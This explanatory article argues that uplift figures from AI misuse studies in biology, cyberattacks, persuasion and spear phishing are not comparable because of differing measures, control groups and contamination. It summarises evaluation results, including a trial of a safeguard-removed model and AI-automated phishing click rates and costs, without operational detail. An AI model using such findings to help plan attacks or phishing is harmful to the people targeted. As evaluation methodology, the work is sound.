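# Why uplift percentages from different AI misuse studies cannot be compared

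## What an uplift percentage measures and who relies on it

A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one. Researchers borrowed the method from medicine and economics, and some now use it to study misuse, testing whether an AI system would help someone plan a biological attack, break into a computer network or sway voters. People usually cite the result as a single number.

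Three such numbers appeared between February and May 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems than novices with only the internet. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) described a trial by the research institute RAND in which AI access raised the share of novices who completed the easiest of three cyberattack exercises by 18 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition after talking to an AI system instructed to persuade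 them than after an AI chat on a neutral topic.

The largest number does not indicate the greatest danger, and it isn't obvious which number is the largest. The biology figure looks small beside 18 and 19.7, but it is a ratio, and the same result expressed as a gap in percentage points is about 12. The petition figure is the highest on the list, though it concerns the mildest act. Each number measures something different, and people who quote one tend to omit what it measures.

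### From participants to a number

Uplift, strictly defined, is the change in people's performance on a task that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated alternative. The trials in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) show the usual way of measuring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group (participants without the AI system under study) had basic internet resources. The AI group (participants with that system) had the internet and a test version of Claude without the usual refusals or filters. Anthropic removed these safeguards to find out the most the model could contribute. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group, and their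 plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

Each participant has two possible scores, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it, and the uplift for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these scores for any given attempt, so they compare groups instead. If volunteers chose their own group, the keener or more skilful ones might gather in one of them, and the difference in scores could reflect those traits as well as the effect of the AI. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. The control group's mean score then estimates what the AI group would have scored without the AI, and the difference between the two means estimates the average uplift.

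Not every uplift study randomises throughout. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 participants with a science and programming background to one condition each, but their other ten participants alternated between working with and without LLMs from task to task. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but what someone learns from an LLM on one task can carry over to a later task they do without one.

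The same trial results can be correctly summarized by several different figures. Suppose a trial has 110 participants, 55 in each group, and 11 people in the control group and 22 in the AI group complete the task. The control rate, the share of the control group that succeeds, is 20%, and the AI group's rate is 40%. (Where graders award marks instead of passes, the control rate is the control group's mean score on a scale from 0 to 1.) The percentage-point difference is 20. The success ratio, which statisticians call the risk ratio, is the AI group's rate divided by the control rate, or 2. The odds of success, p/(1−p) where p is a group's success rate, are 0.67 in the AI group and 0.25 in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7.

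Luck plays a part in who succeeds, so a careful report includes a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For the invented trial, the interval around the 20 points is very wide, from about 3 to about 37. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and statisticians call the result not significant. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an estimated shift of 1 percentage point in support for a universal basic income, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

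A small or insignificant difference can also arise because the task is too hard or too easy. Aguirre and colleagues counted end-to-end success, which means completing every required step in a chain of tasks, rather than progress on single steps. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. This is a floor effect, the loss of information when scores cluster at the bottom of a scale. Anthropic saw the opposite, a ceiling effect, in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. Everyone did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, including those with only the internet, so the AI had little room to improve results. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in that pilot and did not treat it as strong evidence either way.

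### The five parts of an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In an uplift study, it has five parts: whose performance is measured, on what tasks, with which AI, against which alternative, and on which scale. The three figures from 2026 differ in nearly all of these parts.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
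| Whose performance | 57 biology novices | Novices in a trial of 157 people | UK adults in a paid survey |
| On what | Eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks | Completing the easiest of three attack chains | Signing a real petition |
| With which AI | Several LLMs of 2025, used at will | Leading models of 2025 | A chatbot under instructions to persuade |
| Against which alternative | Internet without LLMs | No AI access | An AI chat on a neutral topic |
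| On which scale | Ratio | Percentage points | Percentage points |

An agreed scale would help make results comparable, but it would settle only one of the five parts of the estimand. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it, partly because a ratio has no unit and so, they argue, permits comparison across tasks and fields. Even on that scale, a ratio of 2 for students taking a quiz and a ratio of 2 for trained technicians working in a laboratory would describe different people doing different tasks.

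Because each study tests particular AI models, its figure also applies to a particular time. A month after the cyber trial appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), by members of the same team, reported that AI capabilities as of April 2026 made offensive cyber skills much more widely available than the LLMs of 2025 had. The trial's 18-point figure was measured with the older models, so anyone who quotes it as what AI now adds to a novice attacker changes the estimand without saying so.

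A single study can measure two kinds of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and some planned without it on one day and revised with it the next. Comparing people who began with the model against everyone who began without it gives "generative" uplift, the gain when AI helps to write a plan from scratch. Comparing the revised plans with the same people's first drafts gives "revisionist" uplift. The revisionist estimate is harder to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, and a second day of work might have improved them anyway.

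Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND trial, using models from the summer of 2023, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without an LLM and the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. Anthropic compares its own, much more positive result with that one and points to the improvement in models since. Better models very likely explain much of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. RAND scored the viability of attack plans, while Anthropic scored plans for acquiring a weapon.

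### Benchmarks and red teaming

Uplift studies are slow and costly, and most published safety testing takes other forms. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to the model alone. Because no user takes part, the score doesn't measure what a user would get out of the model, and it can be higher or lower than what users score with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues found both cases when they ran several of their biology tests on LLMs alone. On a molecular biology test, the LLMs scored 0.49 by themselves, while novices using LLMs scored 0.25. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices using LLMs scored 0.28 and the best LLM alone scored 0.21, though a few participants had come across some of the questions online, which may have helped.

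In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge the results. Some developers also call that judgement "uplift". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes expert ratings of uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. These exercises had no control group, so each expert had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. A rating of 2 on this scale is unrelated to a success ratio of 2. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools. The capability a model adds can't be measured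 without that baseline.

### Who uses the figures

Developers use uplift trials when they decide on safeguards. Most large developers have set capability thresholds, levels of model capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protections. Anthropic lists uplift trials, along with automated tests, red teaming and outside assessments, as evidence on whether a model has crossed one. A model meets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic attaches no number to that phrase. The company may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Amazon also used the results of the trial when deciding on mitigation and deployment.

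Governments commission such studies and have begun to standardise the vocabulary. The UK AI Security Institute paid for RAND's cyber trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI bodies with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) defines human uplift studies by their comparison with a "status quo" such as an internet search.

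Laws rely on uplift studies less directly. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. An uplift trial is one way to do such an evaluation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming as examples of the evaluations that the EU's code of practice expects from AI providers.

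Much of what outsiders know about how these studies work comes from the same paper by Paskov and colleagues, most of them at RAND or at universities. They started from published uplift studies and asked experts to suggest others. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies. Six dealt mainly with biology, seven tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse, and all but one were randomised controlled trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. That is the size of the invented trial above with its interval of 3 to 37 points, but the median also includes studies of medicine, software engineering and other fields where misuse was not the subject.

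Nine of the 16 studies had been published and four were under review. The interviewees expected the other three to remain unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more, so the sample underrepresents the companies where uplift results inform decisions about releasing a model. Published results can also lack basic details. One interviewee complained that developers' model reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through a long planning exercise.

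Details like these decide what a figure means. Between the recruitment of participants and the use of the result, somebody has to choose:

- which arithmetic turns two rates into one figure
- what the control group and the AI group may use
- who takes part, and how many
- which tasks stand in for the real attack
- whether to count completions or the time they take
- how graders score the work, and how much room the scale leaves at the top and the bottom
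- in persuasion research, which audience to measure, since there the people whose behaviour changes are the targets of the AI and not its users
- how large a gain counts as crossing a capability threshold
- how much of all this to publish

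## How one result yields several percentages

The arithmetic is the easiest of these choices to revisit, because anyone who has both groups' success rates can redo it. In the example below, 5% of the control group succeed without the AI (the control rate, p₀) and 17% of the AI group succeed with it (p₁). Every figure in the right-hand column correctly describes that one result.

| Measure | Formula | From 5% to 17% |
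|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | 12 points |
| Success ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 3.4 |
| Relative increase | (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ | 240% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | about 3.9 |
| Ratio of failure rates | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | about 0.87, or 13% fewer failures |
| Standardised mean difference | (m₁ − m₀) / s | needs graded scores |

(In the last row, m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean scores and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean.)

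If the success rate rises from 5% to 17%, a press officer could truthfully announce a 240% rise in successful attempts or a 13% fall in failed ones. The rate has risen by 12 percentage points, whereas a 12% rise would take it only to 5.6%. The relative increase is the ratio of the two success rates minus one, so "3.4 times as likely" and "240% more likely" mean the same thing. "3.4 times more likely" ought to mean an increase of 340%, to 22%, but most people who write it mean 3.4 times as likely.

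The odds ratio is less intuitive. The odds of success are 5 to 95 in the control group and 17 to 83 in the AI group, which gives an odds ratio of 3.9. This equals the success ratio divided by the ratio of failure rates (3.4 / 0.87). Whenever the AI helps, the failure rate falls, so the divisor is below 1 and the odds ratio is larger than the success ratio. With success rates of 40% and 60%, the success ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25.

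When success is rare in both groups, the failure rates are both close to 1, so the success ratio and the odds ratio nearly agree. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio*, a medical statistics paper, gives rarity as the condition for using one to approximate the other. Success was rare in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The success ratio is 0.79 and the odds ratio is 0.78, so confusing them here would make little difference.

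### Reading "4.16 times more accurate"

The headline figure of the biology study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 4.16, is an odds ratio. In their results, Zhang and colleagues label the interval around it, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio confidence interval. They give the two accuracies, adjusted for variability, as approximately 5% and just over 17%.

Those accuracies support reading 4.16 as an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of success rates, an AI group's rate between 17% and 18% would imply a control rate of 4.1% to 4.3%, which rounds to 4%. As an odds ratio, it implies a control rate of 4.7% to 5%, which rounds to 5%. The novices with LLMs were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as the others. With the control rate fixed at 5%, the interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times. The effect is still large, and treating the odds ratio as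 a ratio of success rates overstates it only modestly because the control rate is low.

The trouble is that the label has not travelled with the number. In the abstract, both in the version for the machine learning conference ICLR and on Scale's website, the interval appears without any mention of odds. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, left the figure out of its blog post about the study altogether. Others have repeated it:

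- *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, has "roughly 4x more accurate", shortly after a 1.4-fold improvement from the laboratory trial. The 1.4 is a success ratio.
- Gupta and colleagues list a "4.16× accuracy uplift" in a table of earlier studies, next to 2.53× and 1.70× for Anthropic, whose graders marked plans against a rubric.
- Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review article, repeat "4.16 times more accurate" and infer that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Later in the same section they warn against comparing such estimates directly.
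- *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, puts the underlying 5% and 17% right beside the headline and still calls it a 4.16× accuracy improvement, although 17 is not 4.16 times 5.

The laboratory trial's results are also easy to confuse. Hong and colleagues' figure of 1.4 is the success ratio for completing a typical task. They used odds ratios to compare how far participants progressed through the steps of each task, and they describe such a ratio as "how much more likely" someone with an LLM was to reach a more advanced step. *From Protocol to Pipette* applies the 1.4 to the steps rather than to task completion.

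An odds ratio can be turned back into a success rate only with the help of a control rate:

p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

where OR is the odds ratio. The next table holds the odds ratio at 4.16 and moves the control rate.

| Control rate | AI group's rate | Difference | Success ratio | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 3% |
| 5% | 18% | 13 points | 3.6 | 14% |
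| 20% | 51% | 31 points | 2.5 | 39% |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points | 1.6 | 61% |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points | 1.2 | 72% |

In the top row, 96 out of 100 people fail even with the AI, while in the bottom row most people succeed without it. Anyone who treats an odds ratio as a multiplier of accuracy would describe both as "4.16 times more accurate". Success ratios have a milder form of the same problem. A doubling can mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so readers need the control rate to interpret either kind of ratio.

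The choice of measure can even reverse the order of two results. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the control group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells in culture. The digital tasks in the worked example, which uses the biology study's rounded accuracies, show much more uplift than cell culture by success ratio (3.4 against 1.25) and by odds ratio (3.9 against 1.8). But cell culture shows slightly more uplift in percentage points (13.5 against 12) and a larger fall in failures (30% against 13%).

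Cell culture had the most promising result of the laboratory tasks, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group did no better than the control group over the whole core sequence. Chan and colleagues may well be right that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work, but the size of the 4.16 is poor evidence for it.

### Why adjusting for background changes an odds ratio

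Researchers often adjust their results for covariates, which are traits they record before the experiment starts, such as prior biology knowledge. In a randomised trial, they usually adjust to get a more precise estimate. With an odds ratio, adjusting also changes the quantity they are estimating.

Suppose that half the people in each group have studied biology and half have not. Among those who haven't, the AI raises the success rate from 10% to 50%. Among those who have, it raises the rate from 50% to 90%. The odds ratio is 9 in both cases. If we pool everyone, the success rate is 30% in the control group and 70% in the AI group, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4 even though the underlying results are the same.

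Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The 9 is a conditional odds ratio, which compares people with the same background, and the 5.4 is a marginal one, which compares the groups as wholes. They differ because odds rise more and more steeply as a success rate approaches 100%, so averaging the rates and then converting to odds gives a different answer from converting first and then averaging. The gap occurs even in an ideal trial whenever the covariate predicts the outcome. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper about comparing such estimates, stresses that sample size and flawed randomisation do not cause it.

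That paper includes a model with an extreme gap between the individual and average odds ratios. Participants differ on a trait spread evenly between −10 and 10, and each one-point increase adds 1 to the logarithm of their odds of success. The treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, but the average success rate rises only from 50% to about 61.5%, an odds ratio of 1.6. The average changes so little because most participants are so far up or down the scale that they would almost certainly succeed or fail with or without the treatment.

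With the other measures, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two halves. In the biology-course example, the difference is 40 points in each half and 40 points overall. The success ratio is 5 for the beginners, 1.8 for the others and 2.3 overall. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* derives the weights for this ratio, which are each half's share of the people who would have succeeded without the treatment. Those shares are one sixth for the beginners and five sixths for the others, and (1/6 × 5) + (5/6 × 1.8) is 2.3. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, describes this contrast between the success ratio and the odds ratio as well established.

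Two uplift teams with identical data could therefore publish odds ratios of 9 and 5.4, both correct, because one adjusted for biology courses and the other did not. The 4.16 is probably a conditional odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues adjusted for variability before they gave accuracies of 5% and 17%. The AI group's raw average was higher than 17% on most question sets. An odds ratio computed from raw pooled scores could well be different, so comparing 4.16 with another study's odds ratio would require knowing what each team adjusted for.

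### Scores instead of passes and failures

Many uplift studies award marks for written plans. A standardised mean difference divides the gap between the groups' average marks by the standard deviation of participants' marks, so it depends on who took part. If an AI adds 10 marks on a 100-mark rubric and the standard deviation is 20, the standardised difference is 0.5. If the study is repeated with people of more similar ability, so that the standard deviation is 10, the same 10-mark gain gives a standardised difference of 1. Inconsistent grading lowers the standardised difference because it adds to the spread.

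Statisticians accept this drawback because the measure lets them combine studies that used different scales. Scores on an 11-point scale and a 100-mark rubric have no common unit, but both can be expressed in standard deviations. Pass/fail results can be converted approximately by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, so an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes roughly 0.79. The conversion assumes that passing or failing depends on an underlying ability whose distribution is bell-shaped and equally wide in both groups. Few uplift studies provide a way to check this.

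A ratio of scores is more likely to mislead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which ten novices drafted plans for reconstructing a virus with the company's new model, Beam, and ten did so with a rival model, Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Dividing the means gives a ratio of 16.5, which looks like an enormous advantage for Kimi K3, but Reflection reports only the means and says that the study is not statistically significant.

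The ratio of 16.5 depends on very few points, because a mean of 0.4 across ten people is only 4 points in total. If a single Beam user had scored 4 points more, the mean would have been 0.8 and the ratio would have halved to about 8, while the gap between the means would only have shrunk from 6.2 to 5.8. The ratio also depends on the rubric's zero point. If everybody got one extra point for handing in a plan, the ratio would fall from 16.5 to 5.4.

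A ratio of marks also doesn't translate into a ratio of success chances. A plan with twice the marks of another may be no more likely to work if both lack the same essential step, or vastly more likely if only the lower-scoring plan lacks it. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each part of a plan on 11-point scales, and separately estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the part would succeed. Dividing one group's average estimated chance by the other's gives a number with a clear meaning, though it is only as good as the experts' guesses. The 11-point ratings can't be meaningfully divided in this way, because a plan rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as accurate as one rated 4.

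### Which measure carries over to other people

Statisticians disagree about the best measure, mostly because they want it for different purposes. The percentage-point difference is the natural choice for counting additional successes. A difference of 12 points means 12 more successes for every 100 people who get the AI, or one for about every eight. Medical researchers call the latter figure, about eight, the number needed to treat. Someone could estimate how many more attacks would succeed by multiplying the number of attempts by the difference, provided that the attackers resembled the participants.

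The best argument for ratios is that they may carry over better to populations whose control rate differs from the trial's, as it usually will. In medicine, ratios often vary less from one trial to the next than differences do, so many statisticians prefer to take the ratio from a trial and apply it to the control rate of the population they care about. A simple example gives a plausible reason for this. Suppose an attack takes both a sound plan and enough money, that the two are unrelated, and that AI helps only with the plan, raising the chance of a sound one from 10% to 34%. If half of all attackers have the money, the success rate rises from 5% to 17%. If only one in fifty has it, the success rate rises from 0.2% to 0.68%. The success ratio is 3.4 in both cases, but the difference falls from 12 percentage points to about half a point.

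Under a different mechanism, the ratio of failure rates stays constant instead. Suppose the AI solves the entire problem unaided about one time in eight, regardless of what the user can do. About one in eight of the people who would otherwise have failed then succeed, however many of them there are. Quiz questions that a novice can paste into a chatbot look more like this case, while laboratory work, where somebody still has to do things by hand, looks more like the first. So even if ratios carry over better, choosing which ratio to use requires some view of how the AI helps.

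The choice of measure changes what the worked example predicts for a more skilled group with a control rate of 40%. If the difference in success rates stays the same, 52% of the group will succeed with the AI. If the ratio of failure rates stays the same, 48% will succeed, and if the odds ratio stays the same, 72% will. A constant ratio of success rates would predict 136%, which is impossible.

*Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* points out that a success ratio of 2 cannot apply to a group whose control rate is 60%, since the resulting rate would be 120%. It calls this sort of problem a major reason why analysts of medical trials tend to estimate odds ratios and related measures. An odds ratio gives a possible success rate whatever the control rate. It also treats success and failure alike, so counting failures instead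 of successes just turns 3.9 into 1/3.9. The success ratio lacks this symmetry, because 3.4 times the successes and 0.87 times the failures cannot be worked out from each other without the control rate. Logistic regression, the standard model for pass/fail results, also produces odds ratios directly. These are good reasons for using an odds ratio inside an analysis, but weaker ones for putting it in an abstract, where readers will take it for a multiplier of success.

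Which group seems the greater worry can also depend on whether gains are measured in relative or absolute terms. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may get less relative uplift from AI than other actors because their capabilities are already high, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a state has specialists and advanced facilities to use them. A rise from 60% to 72% multiplies the success rate by only 1.2, but it is the same 12-point gain as the novices' rise from 5% to 17%. Calculating either gain for real attackers requires knowing how often they would succeed without AI, and a trial with volunteers measures that only for the volunteers.

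## What the control group and the AI group may use

"Without AI" means different things in different studies. A control group may have a search engine, an older chatbot, expert help or no help at all, and the same people doing the same task would succeed at a different rate under each condition. The AI group's tools vary just as much. One trial supplies a single model with its safeguards removed, while another offers a choice of commercial chatbots that sometimes refuse to answer.

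### Five alternatives to the AI

Suppose that 17% of novices complete a task with a new model. The table compares that 17% with five invented control rates.

| What the control group has | Control rate | Difference | Success ratio | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 16 points | 17 | What is the model worth to someone with nothing else? |
| Web search without AI | 5% | 12 points | 3.4 | What does it add to the older internet? |
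| Web search as it is now, AI summaries included | 8% | 9 points | 2.1 | What does it add to what everybody already has? |
| The previous model | 13% | 4 points | 1.3 | What does this release add? |
| An expert's own skills | 20% | −3 points | 0.85 | Can a novice with the model replace an expert? |

The same performance is a seventeenfold gain in the first row and a slight loss in the last. All the rows are correct, but a reader who sees only "17 times" or "1.3 times" cannot tell which comparison the study made. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described wide variation in what control groups may use. Some studies limit the control group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others give it human experts or different software.

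Biology studies usually give the control group web search, which Anthropic justifies as the "most easily accessible alternative" to an LLM. But what counts as web search varies between studies. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, control participants searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written overview. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked every LLM tool they knew of, as well as email and messaging apps, and participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. The limits on email, messaging and posting applied to both groups, but they probably hindered the control group more, because the AI group could still ask an LLM questions. A novice at home can ask strangers on a forum, so the trial's control rate may be somewhat low.

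Researchers can also give the control group part of the solution. For one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper the task was based on. They think this probably reduced the uplift, since an LLM might otherwise have helped novices find the right source. The exercise was therefore closer to a test of interpreting a paper, with or without an LLM, than of starting from nothing.

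Comparing a model with an earlier one measures the gain from one release to the next, which is narrower than the gain from having advanced AI at all. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports both kinds of comparison from a virology trial by Anthropic. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, or about a third fewer. Mean scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.27 for the control condition to 0.68 for one labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". The comparison with Opus 4.6 is the relevant one for deciding whether to release Mythos Preview when Opus 4.6 is already on sale, while the comparison with the control condition is relevant to planning defences against people who have either model.

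Studies use human experts more often as a benchmark than as a strict control group. Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of their question sets, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except LLMs and colleagues, so the results do not show how experts with LLMs would have done. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues used no novices. They ranked AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) against ten security professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines, and their own agent came second overall. This ranking shows how good the agent is, but it does not estimate how much a person would gain from using it.

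### Phishing emails against two baselines

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into, for example, clicking a malicious link, and spear phishing tailors the message to the target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people recruited mainly around universities and counted who clicked. (The participants were the targets, and the researchers played the attackers.) They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email:

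- a generic phishing email: 12% clicked
- an email by human experts: 54%
- an email that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself: 54%
- an AI email that a human had checked and could edit: 56%

The fully automated AI emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the generic email's (4.5 times as high, or 350% higher), but no higher than that of the experts' emails. The paper's abstract gives both comparisons in one sentence, but the comparison with the generic email has been repeated more widely. Microsoft's 2025 report on digital threats puts the click rate for AI-automated phishing at 54%, "a 4.5× increase". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* explains that increase as 54% against 12% for conventional phishing, the same two rates that Heiding and colleagues found, but leaves out the experts' 54%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language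 Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), repeats all four click rates and omits the 350% from its abstract.

The result "no better than experts" needs as much caution as "350% better". With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from roughly −28 to +28 percentage points, so the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for their whole group, offering places on interdisciplinary research projects, while the AI tool looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually. The study therefore compares a tailored AI email with a semi-tailored human one. The generic email began as ordinary spam, but mail programs kept blocking it, so the researchers toned it down until it got through.

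The AI did require much less labour than human experts. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target when they did the AI tool's job by hand for four targets. Checking and correcting an AI-written email took under three minutes, and the fully automated version cost about four cents an email. At the same click rate, an attacker with unlimited expert time might gain nothing from the tool, while one with a mailing list of thousands would gain a great deal.

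*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger successor, tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. It reports a click rate of 10.0% for emails personalised by LLMs, 3.7% for a generic LLM email and 4.1% for a generic human one. A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of those who received one clicked. Personalising with an LLM therefore multiplies clicks by 2.4 or 2.7 if the alternative is a generic email, but cuts them by more than half if the alternative is an email written individually by a human expert.

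Two differences may explain why the AI matched the humans in one study and fell well short in the other. The human writer in the German study personalised every email, which the experts in the earlier study did not. Czybik and colleagues also deliberately used modest LLMs that an attacker could run privately, while Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial ones. We can't tell from these two studies how much each difference matters.

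The "almost triples" in the German study's abstract also somewhat overstates the effect of personalising. Every personalised email went to someone with public information online, because the LLM needed that information to personalise the email, but about 86% of the generic emails went to people without any. People with an online presence clicked on generic emails more often. Averaging the paper's rates for those people gives about 7% for the generic LLM email and 5% for the generic human one. The personalised rate was 10.4% of the emails delivered (the published 10.0% divides by emails sent). On this fairer comparison, the personalised rate is about 1.5 times the generic LLM rate and 2.1 times the generic human rate. These ratios are rough because the generic rates come from only a few hundred people in all.

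*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails with real phishing emails from an industry database. It asks people to rate how suspicious each email looks, because sending the emails to their intended targets would raise ethical problems. Its results can't be compared with either set of percentages because it measures suspicion rather than clicks.

### When the control group uses AI

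A control group can also get more help than the researchers intended. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants use forbidden AI tools themselves, from spillover, in which AI help reaches them indirectly, for example through a friend in the other group. Contamination is easy because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. One of their interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug.

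If a fraction c of the control group secretly uses the AI and does as well as the AI group, the control rate that researchers observe is

p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀)

where p₀ is the true control rate and p₁ the AI group's rate. Take rates of 5% and 17% again. If a quarter of the control group cheats, the observed control rate rises to 8%. The percentage-point difference shrinks from 12 to 9, a loss of one quarter, but the success ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.1. When the control rate is low, a few cheats can do a lot of damage to a ratio.

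Hong and colleagues tried to prevent this by supplying the laptops and phones that participants worked on, blocking LLMs with firewalls on both the devices and the network, and putting the two groups in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use. If those four had benefited fully from the AI, the ratio in the example would fall from 3.4 to 3.0. Excluding them from the analysis did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

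Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their platform logged every LLM call made through it, but they could not rule out LLM use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. That is reasonable, but real attackers care about succeeding, and a study that pays participants for success to imitate this also gives its control group a motive to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note this trade-off and say that several interviewees would rather give participants incentives to follow the rules than rely on surveillance.

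Another suggestion from the interviews is an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. But the people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, or the most determined, so excluding them means the control group is no longer a random half of the volunteers. Reporting the result both with and without these participants, as Hong and colleagues did, is safer than choosing one.

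### As search itself becomes AI

Firewalls can keep chatbots out of a laboratory, but they also make the laboratory less like the world outside. The network of government AI bodies defines uplift against a "status quo" such as an internet search. Google now puts AI-written text above many of its search results. As fewer people search without this text, a control group that does so becomes less representative of the status quo.

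An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues pointed out that studies of Copilot, an AI programming assistant, compared it with tools that already had autocomplete, and that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. A control group therefore cannot be purely "no AI"; researchers can only choose a date and exclude AI tools introduced after it.

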